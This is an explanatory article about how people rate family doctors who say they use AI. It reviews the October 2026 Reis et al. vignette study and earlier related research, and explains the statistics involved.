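# The trust penalty for doctors who tell patients they use AI

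## How doctors use AI and how experiments measure trust in them

The AI-use penalty is the drop in a doctor's ratings when people learn that the doctor uses artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers usually measure it by describing an invented doctor to several hundred people, telling some of them that the doctor uses AI, and comparing the ratings. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues reported in October 2026 that people see family doctors who advertise their use of AI as less warm and less competent than those who say they never use it. What such a result means for real practices depends partly on what doctors do with AI and partly on how well questionnaire ratings measure trust.

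### What doctors use AI for

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full results, in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show that 72% of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question had brought at least one AI tool into their work. The association reaches 81% by adding the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 figure includes no such group, so the fairer comparison is 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, which is still a very fast rise. The average number of uses per doctor also went up, from 1.1 to 2.3, though the 2026 questionnaire offered a slightly longer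 list to choose from.

Most of what these doctors do with AI is reading and writing:

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
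| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

A patient who hears that a doctor "uses AI" may well imagine the AI making the diagnosis. By this count, about one doctor in six uses AI to help with diagnosis. That share may soon grow. Among doctors who thought such a tool relevant to their practice, 45% either already used AI to help with diagnosis or expected to by the end of 2026.

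Doctors also use AI for clinical decisions, not just paperwork. In October 2026 a team led from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published a study of OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians put medical questions to an AI system. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, about 950,000 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent it about 270 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Clinical decisions, especially about treatment, accounted for 51.9% of the questions, while diagnosis made up 13.9%. Much of what doctors might report in a survey as "summaries of research" could therefore be questions about what to do for a current patient.

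Many of those questions also fell outside the doctor's own field. The share ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty and was highest in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the study. Relative to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most. The researchers counted questions but did not check the answers, so their data cannot show whether patients did better or worse. The data also cannot show what share of all doctors use AI, because everyone included had already signed up to one product. The medical blog Iamedicale points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026) that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence and that the journal's publisher licenses content to the platform, which gives both a commercial interest in it.

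In the American Medical Association survey, 76% of doctors said AI helps them care for patients, but 40% were as concerned as they were excited. Their greatest worries were patients' privacy and the relationship between patient and doctor. Patients tend to say they want to know when a doctor uses AI.

### Why patients go by cues

Patients can tell whether a doctor listens, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the doctor chose the right drug. They lack the medical knowledge to judge, and a poor choice may take months to become apparent, if it ever does. Patients who take a pill on a doctor's advice therefore have to trust the doctor in a fairly strict sense. They accept being vulnerable to the doctor's actions because they expect the doctor to do something important for them, whether or not they can check.

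Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) describe the trustworthiness assessment model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which are evidence they can observe. The inference is accurate only if good cues are available and people notice them and weigh them properly. The model is about judgements of AI systems, but Schlicker and colleagues built it from older theories of how people judge one another's character. Reis and colleagues apply it to patients' judgements of doctors, treating the statement that a doctor uses AI as a cue.

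Some cues sway people without being good evidence. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of humanlike features, which tend to make people trust a machine more, although a designer can add them to any machine, good or bad. A doctor's clothes may work in a similar way, and *The impact of how physicians self‐present* compares the white lab coat with business dress for this reason. If people rate a doctor lower on learning that the doctor uses AI, they have evidently treated the information as a cue. Ratings cannot show whether it is a good cue, that is, whether doctors who use AI really are worse or better at their work.

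People don't always act on their judgement of whether a doctor is trustworthy. They also weigh the risks and benefits of the particular decision, and sometimes they have little choice. Someone with doubts about the only doctor in town may still book an appointment.

Psychologists have proposed many dimensions on which people use these cues to judge strangers, but *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, a paper on patients and the people who treat them, reduces more than fifty years of research to two: warmth, which is whether the other person means well, and competence, which is whether that person is able. A patient needs both from a doctor, because a kind doctor may lack the skill to treat them and a skilled surgeon may recommend an operation for the fee.

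Researchers typically measure warmth and competence by asking participants to rate several related qualities, often from 1 to 7, and averaging the ratings, because an answer about any single word is noisy. Reis and colleagues, for instance, measure warmth through qualities such as empathy and sincerity, and competence through qualities such as skill and intelligence. They also count trustworthiness as part of warmth, following one tradition in psychology, whereas other theories treat trustworthiness as a broader concept that includes both competence and good intentions. Two studies that report an effect on "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

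### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette is a short description of a person or situation in words, pictures or film. In a vignette experiment, people judge an invented case, and the researchers randomly vary one detail of it. Suppose a researcher makes two versions of a leaflet for a fictional Dr Miller, identical except that one shows a framed diploma on the wall behind the doctor. Two hundred people each see one version, chosen at random by a computer. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because people who like doctors, people who have had bad experiences with them, the old and the sick should each be split roughly equally between the two groups. If the group that saw the diploma gives clearly higher ratings, the diploma is the likely reason.

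Researchers can vary several details at once, such as the diploma and the doctor's age, to learn whether one changes the effect of the other. The number of versions grows quickly. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* gives the example of one detail with two forms and three details with four forms each, which make 128 vignettes. Researchers can manage this by showing each person several versions. A comparison is within-subjects when the same person rates the versions being compared, and between-subjects when different people do.

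What the comparison group reads matters as much as the detail being tested. In an experiment on AI, that group might read nothing about AI, so its members will make their own assumptions, or it might read that the doctor never uses AI, which has its own appeal.

Cox and Fritz (2022), in *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, survey the ways of studying how doctors and patients communicate, and identify several strengths of vignettes. Researchers can isolate a cause, which they can rarely do by watching real consultations. They can test ways of talking that might harm a real patient. They also avoid the problem that people do not like to criticise their own doctor in surveys. But vignettes are less realistic than real consultations. Participants only imagine being the patient, have no history with the doctor and, most importantly, do not have their health at stake. A written vignette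 also draws them in less than a film does. A vignette experiment can measure what people think of the doctor and what they say they would do, such as whether they would follow the treatment plan. Researchers need another kind of study to find out whether patients actually take the tablets and whether they get better.

Most participants in such experiments now come from online panels. On Prolific, one of the best known, researchers pay people to complete studies. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared Prolific with four other sources of participants. People on Prolific and CloudResearch, a similar service, were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had just read than people on Amazon's MTurk, people recruited through the survey firm Qualtrics, or students.

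Attentive participants may not be typical of the population. Prolific offers what it calls a representative sample, with quotas that match American adults on age, gender and race, but the quotas don't account for other traits. People who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with computers than most people, which Reis and colleagues list as a limitation of their own sample. This difference might affect the results of a study about AI.

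### How to read the numbers

Researchers call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would seldom arise by chance alone. The usual threshold is 5%, written p < 0.05. At that threshold, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even when no real differences exist. A researcher who looks at old and young people, men and women, and ten different ratings can easily run twenty tests.

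In a preregistered analysis, researchers publicly record their hypothesis and method before collecting any data, so they cannot pick the test to suit the result. An exploratory analysis is one they did not commit to beforehand. Exploration is a respectable way to find things, but its results are closer to good leads than to findings until someone repeats them with new participants.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a difference, because with enough participants even a trivial difference will be significant. Researchers measure size separately, using effect sizes. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains the two that matter most here.

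Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores within the groups. Say that people who saw Dr Miller's diploma rate the doctor's competence at 5.5 on average, that the others give 5.0, and that individual ratings in both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Then

d = (5.5 − 5.0) / 1 = 0.5.

The groups' average ratings are half a standard deviation apart, so the groups overlap a great deal. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the diploma will give the higher rating about 64% of the time. If the diploma had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

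Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, once the other factors are set aside. Imagine that the leaflets vary both the diploma and the doctor's age, and call the total variation in the ratings 100 units. (The units are sums of squared differences from the average.) The diploma accounts for 6 of them, the doctor's age for 14, and the remaining 80 come from everything else that makes people answer differently. Leaving out the 14 that belong to age, we get

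partial eta squared = 6 / (6 + 80) = 0.07,

or 7%. The figure looks small beside a d of 0.5, but the two scales are simply different. With two groups of equal size and nothing else varied, a d of 0.5 is the same effect as a partial eta squared of about 0.06.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the corresponding values for eta squared are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14. Lakens advises against relying on these labels because they are arbitrary and a small effect can matter a great deal. For example, a programme that reliably lowered suicide rates would be worth having at a d of 0.1. Partial eta squared also depends on the design of the study, so any comparison between experiments has to take into account whether the same people rated every condition. In an invented set of ratings that Lakens uses, two films differ by one point on average. Partial eta squared is 0.26 if different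 people rated each film and 0.71 if the same people rated both.

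## What the October 2026 study did and found

Patients rate doctors differently depending on the doctor's race, gender and age, even when nobody mentions AI. Attitudes to AI in medicine also differ between women and men, and between Black and White people. Reis and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI-use penalty depends on who the doctor is and who is judging. They publicly registered their hypotheses, analysis plan and target sample size, collected their data in November 2025, and published the results in npj Digital Medicine on 1 October 2026.

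### Who took part

The researchers recruited 1,200 American adults through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and race. They calculated that they needed 800, in eight groups of 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.4 between two groups. The other 400 allowed for dropouts and unequal group sizes. They then removed 170 people who had failed at least one check at the end of the study, leaving 1,030.

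The 1,030 participants were 47 years old on average and included 520 women and 487 men. Of all participants, 674 described themselves as White, 123 as Black, 96 as Hispanic and 72 as Asian. About 61% had a university degree, for which the sample had no quota.

The study surveyed adults online, for pay, about fictional doctors. The researchers asked whether respondents considered themselves patients given their current health, but participants did not have to be ill or looking for a doctor.

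The participants as a group also had fairly positive attitudes to AI, which Reis and colleagues list as a limitation. This makes the penalty somewhat more surprising, since one might expect such people not to mind a doctor using AI. A more sceptical public might react more strongly, but this sample cannot show whether it would.

### Three advertisements each

Participants thought they were doing market research. The instructions asked them to review three advertisements for family doctors, supposedly to find the most suitable one for a medical practice, and they learned the real purpose only afterwards. A cover story like this makes the task feel more consequential and helps hide the hypothesis from participants, who might otherwise give the answers they think the researcher wants.

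Each advertisement showed a doctor's portrait and name along with a statement about AI. The researchers made the portraits with Google's image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and combined common American first names with surnames typical of the doctor's supposed race. The statement was either "We use AI tools for diagnostics and therapy" or "We never use AI tools for diagnostics and therapy". Each advertisement stayed on screen for 20 seconds before the questions appeared.

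The design was 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, which is shorthand for four details and the number of forms each could take:

- the doctor uses AI or never uses it
- the doctor is a woman or a man
- the doctor is younger or older
- the doctor is White, Black or Asian

That makes 24 combinations. The first three details varied between participants, making eight groups, and the doctor's race varied within each group. For example, one group saw three older women who all used AI, one White, one Black and one Asian, while another group saw three older women who never used it.

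No participant compared a doctor who uses AI with one who never does. This is a strength of the design, because anyone who saw both versions would quickly have worked out what the study was about. Participants did see the doctor's race change from one advertisement to the next, so some may have guessed that race was of interest and answered carefully. Reis and colleagues accepted this risk so that they could recruit fewer people. Varying race between participants as well would have created 24 groups, and at 100 people per group the study would have needed 2,400. They did randomise the order of the three doctors, so that no race always came first.

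The design also made the statement about AI hard to miss. All three advertisements carried the same statement, so each participant had it on screen for at least a minute in total. Reis and colleagues concede that AI use was more salient in the study than it would be in practice, where patients learn many other things about a doctor that may make AI use matter less to them.

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), the comparison group saw an advertisement that did not mention AI. The October 2026 study instead used the statement "never uses AI" so that people would not make their own assumptions. Its results therefore describe the difference between responses to two explicit statements.

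Reis and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed that the portraits were AI-generated. This might have made a doctor who advertised never using AI tools seem slightly less sincere, even though the claim covered only diagnostics and therapy. Any such suspicion would have lowered ratings in the comparison group and made the penalty look smaller than it is, but nobody knows whether this happened.

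### What the questions measured

After each advertisement, participants rated the doctor on thirteen qualities. The warmth score was the average of seven ratings: trustworthiness, empathy, warmth, friendliness, good intentions, good nature and sincerity. The competence score was the average of the other six: competence, confidence, capability, efficiency, intelligence and skilfulness.

Trustworthiness was therefore one item in seven, and the study has no separate result for trust. The results are easy to confuse with those of the 2025 advertisement study, in which Reis and colleagues measured trustworthiness separately. Answers to the warmth items were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to different items agree more closely, was 0.97 for both scores. With seven items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.82 between any two of them. Ratings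 of trustworthiness probably fell along with the rest, but the warmth score cannot show whether they fell more or less than ratings of friendliness.

*A systematic literature review of the stereotype content model*, which covers research on warmth and competence, reports that some researchers split warmth into sociability, such as friendliness, and morality, such as honesty and trustworthiness, and find that morality counts for more. A patient who thinks an AI-using doctor is dishonest has a more serious complaint than one who thinks the doctor is a bit cold, but both complaints would lower the same score.

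Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements: that they would choose this doctor for their next appointment, recommend the doctor to a close friend or relative, follow the doctor's treatment plan, book again after one visit, and seek a second opinion after a diagnosis or treatment plan from this doctor. Finally, they entered the longest journey they would make to the doctor (in minutes), the most they would pay for a visit, and the longest wait they would accept (in days). Few people know what is normal for these, so the researchers supplied the same reference values in every condition.

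The study's only measure of adherence is the question about the treatment plan, which measures intention. Participants had no plan to read or follow. Intentions predict behaviour only moderately. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between what people intended and what they did, which means intention accounted for about 17% of the variation in exercise behaviour.

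Evidence from experiments is more relevant, because researchers change people's intentions, as the line about AI did, and then track their behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* cites a review of 47 such experiments, in which medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. If treatment plans follow the same pattern, any effect on patients' behaviour would be smaller than the effect on these participants' stated intentions.

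### The ten results

Reis and colleagues ran a separate analysis of variance for each outcome. This method separates variation in people's answers associated with the statement about AI from variation among people who saw the same kind of advertisement. F is the first divided by the second, after each is divided by its degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. If the statement made no difference, F would be close to 1.

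For willingness to make an appointment, the result was F(1, 1022) = 79.40. The 1 is the number of statements minus one, and 1,022 is the number of participants minus the eight groups. With only two statements to compare, partial eta squared follows directly from F:

partial eta squared = F / (F + 1022) = 79.40 / 1101.40 = 0.07.

The doctors who used AI did worse on all ten outcomes:

| Outcome | If the doctor uses AI | F | Partial eta squared |
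|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Lower | 38.51 | 0.04 |
| Competence | Lower | 57.30 | 0.05 |
| Would choose for next appointment | Less likely | 79.40 | 0.07 |
| Would recommend to others | Less likely | 60.26 | 0.06 |
| Would follow treatment plan | Less likely | 82.84 | 0.07 |
| Would book again | Less likely | 71.69 | 0.07 |
| Would seek a second opinion | More likely | 30.87 | 0.03 |
| Travel time | Shorter | 31.71 | 0.03 |
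| Payment | Lower | 11.76 | 0.01 |
| Waiting time | Shorter | 21.59 | 0.02 |

The p-value was 0.001 for payment and below 0.001 for everything else, so chance is a very poor explanation of the overall pattern. However, the ten results are not independent, because the same people answered all the questions within a few minutes, and someone who dislikes a doctor will probably give that doctor lower ratings on every question.

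The effects on booking, recommending and following the plan were somewhat larger than those on warmth and competence. Reis and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Noisy measurement probably doesn't explain it, since an average of six or seven ratings should be steadier than a single answer. Perhaps some participants thought the doctor was kind and competent enough but still did not want AI involved in their own treatment. If so, ratings of warmth and competence don't fully measure what bothers people about AI in medicine.

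The small figures for payment, travel and waiting are harder to interpret, because partial eta squared falls when answers vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and open-ended numbers vary enormously. One participant would travel for more than 10,000 minutes, about a week. The researchers dropped values more than three standard deviations from the average for their condition. They also dropped two people whose average travel times were 167 and 333 minutes, when everyone else's was below 70. They had not preregistered either step, and their supplement gives the results without these exclusions. A value of 0.01 for payment could mean that people care less about AI when money is at stake, or only that their guesses about prices vary widely.

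### The doctor's age, gender and race

The study mainly tested whether some doctors are penalized more than others for using AI. After correction for multiple testing, the doctor's age, gender and race made no significant difference to the penalty on any outcome. Participants may still have rated younger and older doctors, or Black and White doctors, differently overall, because these tests compared only the penalty for the statement about AI.

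Ten outcomes and three characteristics make at least thirty tests, so one or two could appear significant by chance. To correct for this, Reis and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks a set of p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold according to its rank. In a set of ten, the smallest is compared with 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is counted as significant, along with every smaller one. The smallest p-value in these tests was 0.028, well above its threshold of 0.005.

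The penalty could still differ between doctors. The 1,030 participants were split into four groups of about 257, one for each combination of the doctor's gender and whether the doctor uses AI or never does. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the women's penalty and the men's only if that difference is about 0.35 standard deviations or more. The entire penalty on booking is a little over half a standard deviation, so the study could easily miss a noticeably larger or smaller penalty for women. The same is true for the doctor's age. The comparison by race is more precise because each participant rated all three doctors and so served as their own comparison. The article's description of the penalty as "largely insensitive" to the doctor's demographics is a fair summary of the tests but a little too strong as a claim about doctors.

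Reis and colleagues then looked at the participants' demographics in analyses they had not preregistered. The penalty was larger among participants under 45 on every measure except the second opinion.

The researchers also found that the warmth penalty varied with the combination of the participant's and doctor's races. Among White and Asian participants, the penalty was largest for White doctors, while among Black participants it was largest for Asian doctors. The researchers suggest that AI use may magnify existing differences in trust and expectations between people of different backgrounds.

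This result is too weak to rely on. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold, and partial eta squared was 0.01. The researchers ran this analysis for all ten outcomes and report such a pattern only for warmth, but they did not correct this analysis for multiple testing. If the ten tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 40%. The outcomes are related, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

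The groups were also small. The 72 Asian and 123 Black participants were split between the two statements about AI, so the penalty for each doctor was based on roughly 36 Asian or 62 Black participants per statement. A few unusual answers could change the ranking of the three doctors. There was also no obvious pattern across the groups, since White participants penalised doctors of their own race most, while Black and Asian participants did not. Because everyone saw the doctor's race change between advertisements, some of the result may come from participants comparing the three doctors or trying to appear fair.

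### The 170 people left out

At the end of the study, participants answered three manipulation checks, which test whether people took in what the researchers varied. Participants had to identify what the advertisements stated about AI, the doctors' gender (male, female or non-binary) and the doctors' age range (25–45 or 45–65). The researchers excluded the 14% of recruits who got at least one answer wrong.

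Excluding people this way can spoil an experiment, as Nakamura and Imai (2026) explain in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*. Careless people sometimes pass the checks by luck, and attentive people sometimes fail because they misread the question. When the checks come after the thing being tested, that thing may also affect who passes. The people who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable, even though a computer assigned them at random.

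If people who dislike AI remember the line about it and people who don't care forget it, removing those who forgot would leave both groups made up largely of people who dislike AI. They would trust the doctor who uses AI less, and the doctor who never does more, than the public would. The trust penalty would then look larger than it is among the public. With other patterns of forgetting, it could look smaller.

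The three checks in this study also catch different failings. Somebody who answers at random has a one in eighteen chance of passing all three. But somebody who looked only at the portraits would know the doctors' gender, could probably judge their age, and would have a one in three chance of guessing the statement about AI. A careful reader, meanwhile, might fail the age check by putting a "younger" doctor in the older bracket, since the only evidence of age was a computer-generated face. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed a media literacy experiment in which about 82% of participants passed each of three checks but only 66% passed all of them. They estimate that more than 66% had absorbed the lesson, so requiring participants to pass every check can exclude good data.

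There was still a reason to put the checks last, since asking about AI before the ratings would have revealed the subject of the supposed market research. Nakamura and Imai also note that early checks can influence later answers.

Reis and colleagues reran the analysis with all participants included, and the results were virtually identical. Keeping everyone preserves the random assignment, so the exclusions cannot have created the penalty. The full sample includes people who never took in the line about AI, which should dilute the effect, but only slightly, because at most 14% failed any check.

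### Why people might mark the doctor down

Reis and colleagues suggest that people read AI use as a sign that the doctor is "outsourcing" important parts of clinical judgement. Such a doctor might seem not to care enough, which would lower the warmth score, or not to know enough, which would lower the competence score. This explanation is plausible and covers both scores, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it.

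A test would require at least asking participants how much of the judgement they think the doctor leaves to the software, and checking whether their answers account for the lower ratings. The existing data fit other explanations just as well. Participants may have worried about software errors or about who would see their medical records, or they may simply have found it odd for a family doctor to advertise using AI.

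The trustworthiness assessment model also gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another. Schlicker and colleagues hold that people judge against their own standards and goals, so two people can notice the same cue and reach different conclusions. A rise in ratings would have been equally consistent with the model.

Some support for the outsourcing idea comes from outside medicine. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six preregistered studies from 2025 by Scott Claessens and colleagues, with 3,935 British participants. The studies tested how people judge someone who uses a tool such as ChatGPT for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to apologies, love letters and wedding vows. Participants saw people who used AI for the personal tasks as lazier and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy. They did so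 even when the user finished the task personally, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. They were far less critical of people who used AI for practical tasks such as coding. The researchers conclude that people take a lack of effort as a sign that the user cares less about the task.

How far the British findings apply to doctors depends on whether people see medicine as a technical or a personal task. Reading a scan seems fairly technical, so the British evidence suggests that doctors would face little or no penalty for using AI to do it. Deciding with a frightened patient whether to operate is much more personal. "Diagnostics and therapy" covers both, and Reis and colleagues did not ask which their participants had in mind. The British studies mainly concern character and motives, so they support the explanation for lower warmth more than the one for lower competence.

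### One line in an advertisement

The disclosure in this experiment was a single sentence in an advertisement, the same for every AI-using doctor. It did not specify what the tools do, how often the doctor relies on them or who makes the final decision, and readers could not ask. A patient told about AI during a consultation hears it directly from the doctor, often someone they have known for years.

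The statement also mentioned diagnostics, for which fewer doctors use AI than for summarising research or writing notes. Because it mentioned diagnostics and therapy together, the experiment cannot show which of the two put people off. The experiment also gives no result for paperwork.

Reis and colleagues also caution that they studied only family doctors, so the results may not hold for surgeons or radiologists. Another limit they name is that the portraits differed in small ways, such as the lighting or a second person in the background, because three identical pictures would have looked strange in a market research study.

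Based on their results, the authors propose that doctors who use AI should stress their own responsibility, share decisions with patients and explain how patients benefit, and that doctors should be trained for these conversations. They add that they are not calling for blind trust, since some scepticism about medical AI is appropriate. The advice may well be good, but the experiment offers no evidence for it, because every AI-using doctor in it said the same thing.

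## The view that mentioning AI lowers trust in a doctor

On this view, people think less of a doctor once they hear that AI is involved, largely regardless of what the AI does or how they hear about it. One sentence in an advertisement for a family doctor is limited evidence for such a general claim. If this view is right, the exact wording of the October 2026 advertisements hardly matters, and a doctor who uses AI only to write up notes should expect a penalty too.

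The best argument for this view is that researchers have found the penalty repeatedly. They have found it with written advice and with pictures of doctors, among patients, students and practising clinicians, and with computer programs much older than ChatGPT.

### Identical advice under three labels

In Reis, Reis and Kunde's *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), participants read four short exchanges from a fictional digital health platform. In each, someone asked a medical question (about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or reflux disease) and received a written reply that didn't show a doctor's name or face. Everyone read the same replies, but some believed a doctor had written them, some an AI chatbot, and some a doctor working with AI. The last group was closest to the truth, since the researchers had generated the replies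 with ChatGPT 3.5 and a doctor had then edited and checked them.

In the first of the two studies, 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities rated replies labelled "human + AI" as less reliable (d = 0.29) and less empathetic (d = 0.26) than replies labelled "human". These effects are small. With a d of 0.29, a person picked at random from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "human + AI" group about 58% of the time. The differences for the plain "AI" label were almost the same (0.28 and 0.27), so mentioning a doctor's involvement did little to reduce the penalty. This counts against the expectation that a supervising doctor would reassure patients.

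Participants found the replies equally easy to understand under all three labels, so they did not rate replies labelled as involving AI lower on every measure. Reis and colleagues suggest that people see clear writing as a technical task that a machine can do as well as a doctor.

The second study repeated the experiment with 1,230 British adults, who matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. It again found gaps in reliability and empathy, all of at least d = 0.21. This time the researchers also asked how willing people would be to follow the advice, and both AI labels lowered willingness by at least d = 0.31. The October 2026 study later found a similar reluctance to follow treatment plans.

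In the second study, however, the "human + AI" label meant "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". A doctor who corrects a chatbot's draft plays a smaller part than one who examines the patient, consults software and then decides. The experiment is good evidence that a doctor's supervision does not restore people's confidence in AI advice, but weaker evidence about trust in a doctor who stays in charge throughout.

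### A penalty even for paperwork

The 2025 advertisement study did concern doctors in charge. In January of that year Reis and colleagues divided 1,276 American adults at random into four groups and showed them advertisements for family doctors. One group's advertisement did not mention AI. The others read that the doctor used it for administrative, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes. Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows:

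| Rating | No mention of AI | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every figure in the three AI columns is significantly lower than the one for no mention of AI. The smallest drop is in competence when the AI is administrative (d = 0.16), and the largest is in willingness to make an appointment when the AI is therapeutic (d = 0.41). Trustworthiness, which was rated separately, fell by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations.

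The results for administrative AI support the general view most strongly. People thought a doctor who used AI for paperwork was less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even though such software gives patients little reason to doubt the doctor's diagnosis. Their willingness to book fell by 0.29 points, more than three fifths of the drop for therapeutic AI. Much of doctors' actual AI use consists of notes, codes and letters, so a penalty for paperwork would affect a great many practices.

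The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly on any rating, but the study could have missed a small difference. With about 319 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was about 0.22 standard deviations or more. The largest difference between any two kinds of AI use was 0.15 standard deviations, in willingness to book, where administrative AI did slightly better than both of the others (p = 0.06 and 0.08). People may well mind AI less when it is used for paperwork, and a larger study could find that they do, but the data show that they still mind it somewhat.

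In 2025 the penalty appeared even though the comparison group read nothing about AI. The October 2026 result therefore can't be explained entirely by doctors who "never" use AI gaining trust because they sounded old-fashioned and personal, with no loss for doctors who do use it.

### Before modern AI

Software that advises doctors goes back at least to the 1970s, when a program called MYCIN used rules to recommend treatments for infections. Such programs later became known as decision support systems, and psychologists were studying what patients thought of them well before people could ask chatbots medical questions.

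*Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments. In the first two, students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. They read about a doctor who used no diagnostic aid, an unspecified aid, or an aid from a prestigious medical centre. A third experiment described the same three doctors to 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In all three, people rated the diagnostic ability of the doctor with no aid highest, even compared with the doctor whose aid came from a prestigious centre.

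In the fourth experiment, 131 third- and fourth-year medical students rated a doctor who either used no aid, followed its recommendation, or overrode it by treating the patient more or less aggressively than recommended. They too gave the highest marks for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no aid. Consulting the aid seems to have lowered the doctor's rating even when the doctor showed independent judgement by overriding it.

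*Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) suggests that people object to the computer aid rather than to doctors seeking help. Participants rated an unaided doctor more favourably than one who used the aid, but not more favourably than one who asked an expert colleague for advice. Two further experiments examined which people object to the aid. Attitudes to statistics made no difference, but people who felt in control of their own health were more negative about care that involved the aid.

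These studies have weaknesses. Seventy-four patients divided into three groups is about 25 per group, and the software of 2007 did far less than a current language model. Their value is historical, because they make it unlikely that the penalty is only a reaction to recent news about chatbots that invent facts, or to the novelty of the word "AI". They cannot show that people in 2007 objected for the same reasons as people now.

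Doctors themselves react similarly. For *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to judge a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. In this survey, run in August and September 2024, the clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 if the doctor used no generative AI, 4.99 if the doctor used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 if the doctor used it as the main tool for making the decision. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the two ratings with AI were roughly 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations below the rating without it.

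The same clinicians considered generative AI moderately useful for making clinical assessments accurate, so people can approve of a tool and still think less of a colleague who uses it. The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, so those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. A colleague's opinion of a doctor's skill also differs from a patient's trust, though it may still affect patients, who often depend on one doctor to refer them to another.

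### What might cause it

Researchers have offered many explanations for the penalty but tested few of them. The usual test is a mediation analysis, which checks whether participants' answers about a suspected cause account for their lower ratings. This does not prove the explanation, because the researchers assign the label at random but not the participants' opinions of the doctor.

The October 2026 study suggested outsourced judgement as a cause but did not test it. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing it. In their mediation analysis, lower ratings of clinical skill accounted for lower ratings of overall competence and of the care the patient received. But ratings of skill and competence measure nearly the same thing, so the analysis does little to explain why AI would make a doctor seem unskilled.

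Perceived laziness would be a better test. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, and could get a second opinion from an AI assistant. Participants thought the doctor lazier when the assistant disagreed with the doctor's recommendation, and found the recommendation more credible when it agreed. The doctor therefore seemed lazier because of the disagreement, not because of the use of AI as such. The outsourcing idea is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 result, since a doctor who asks a colleague hands over some of the judgement too.

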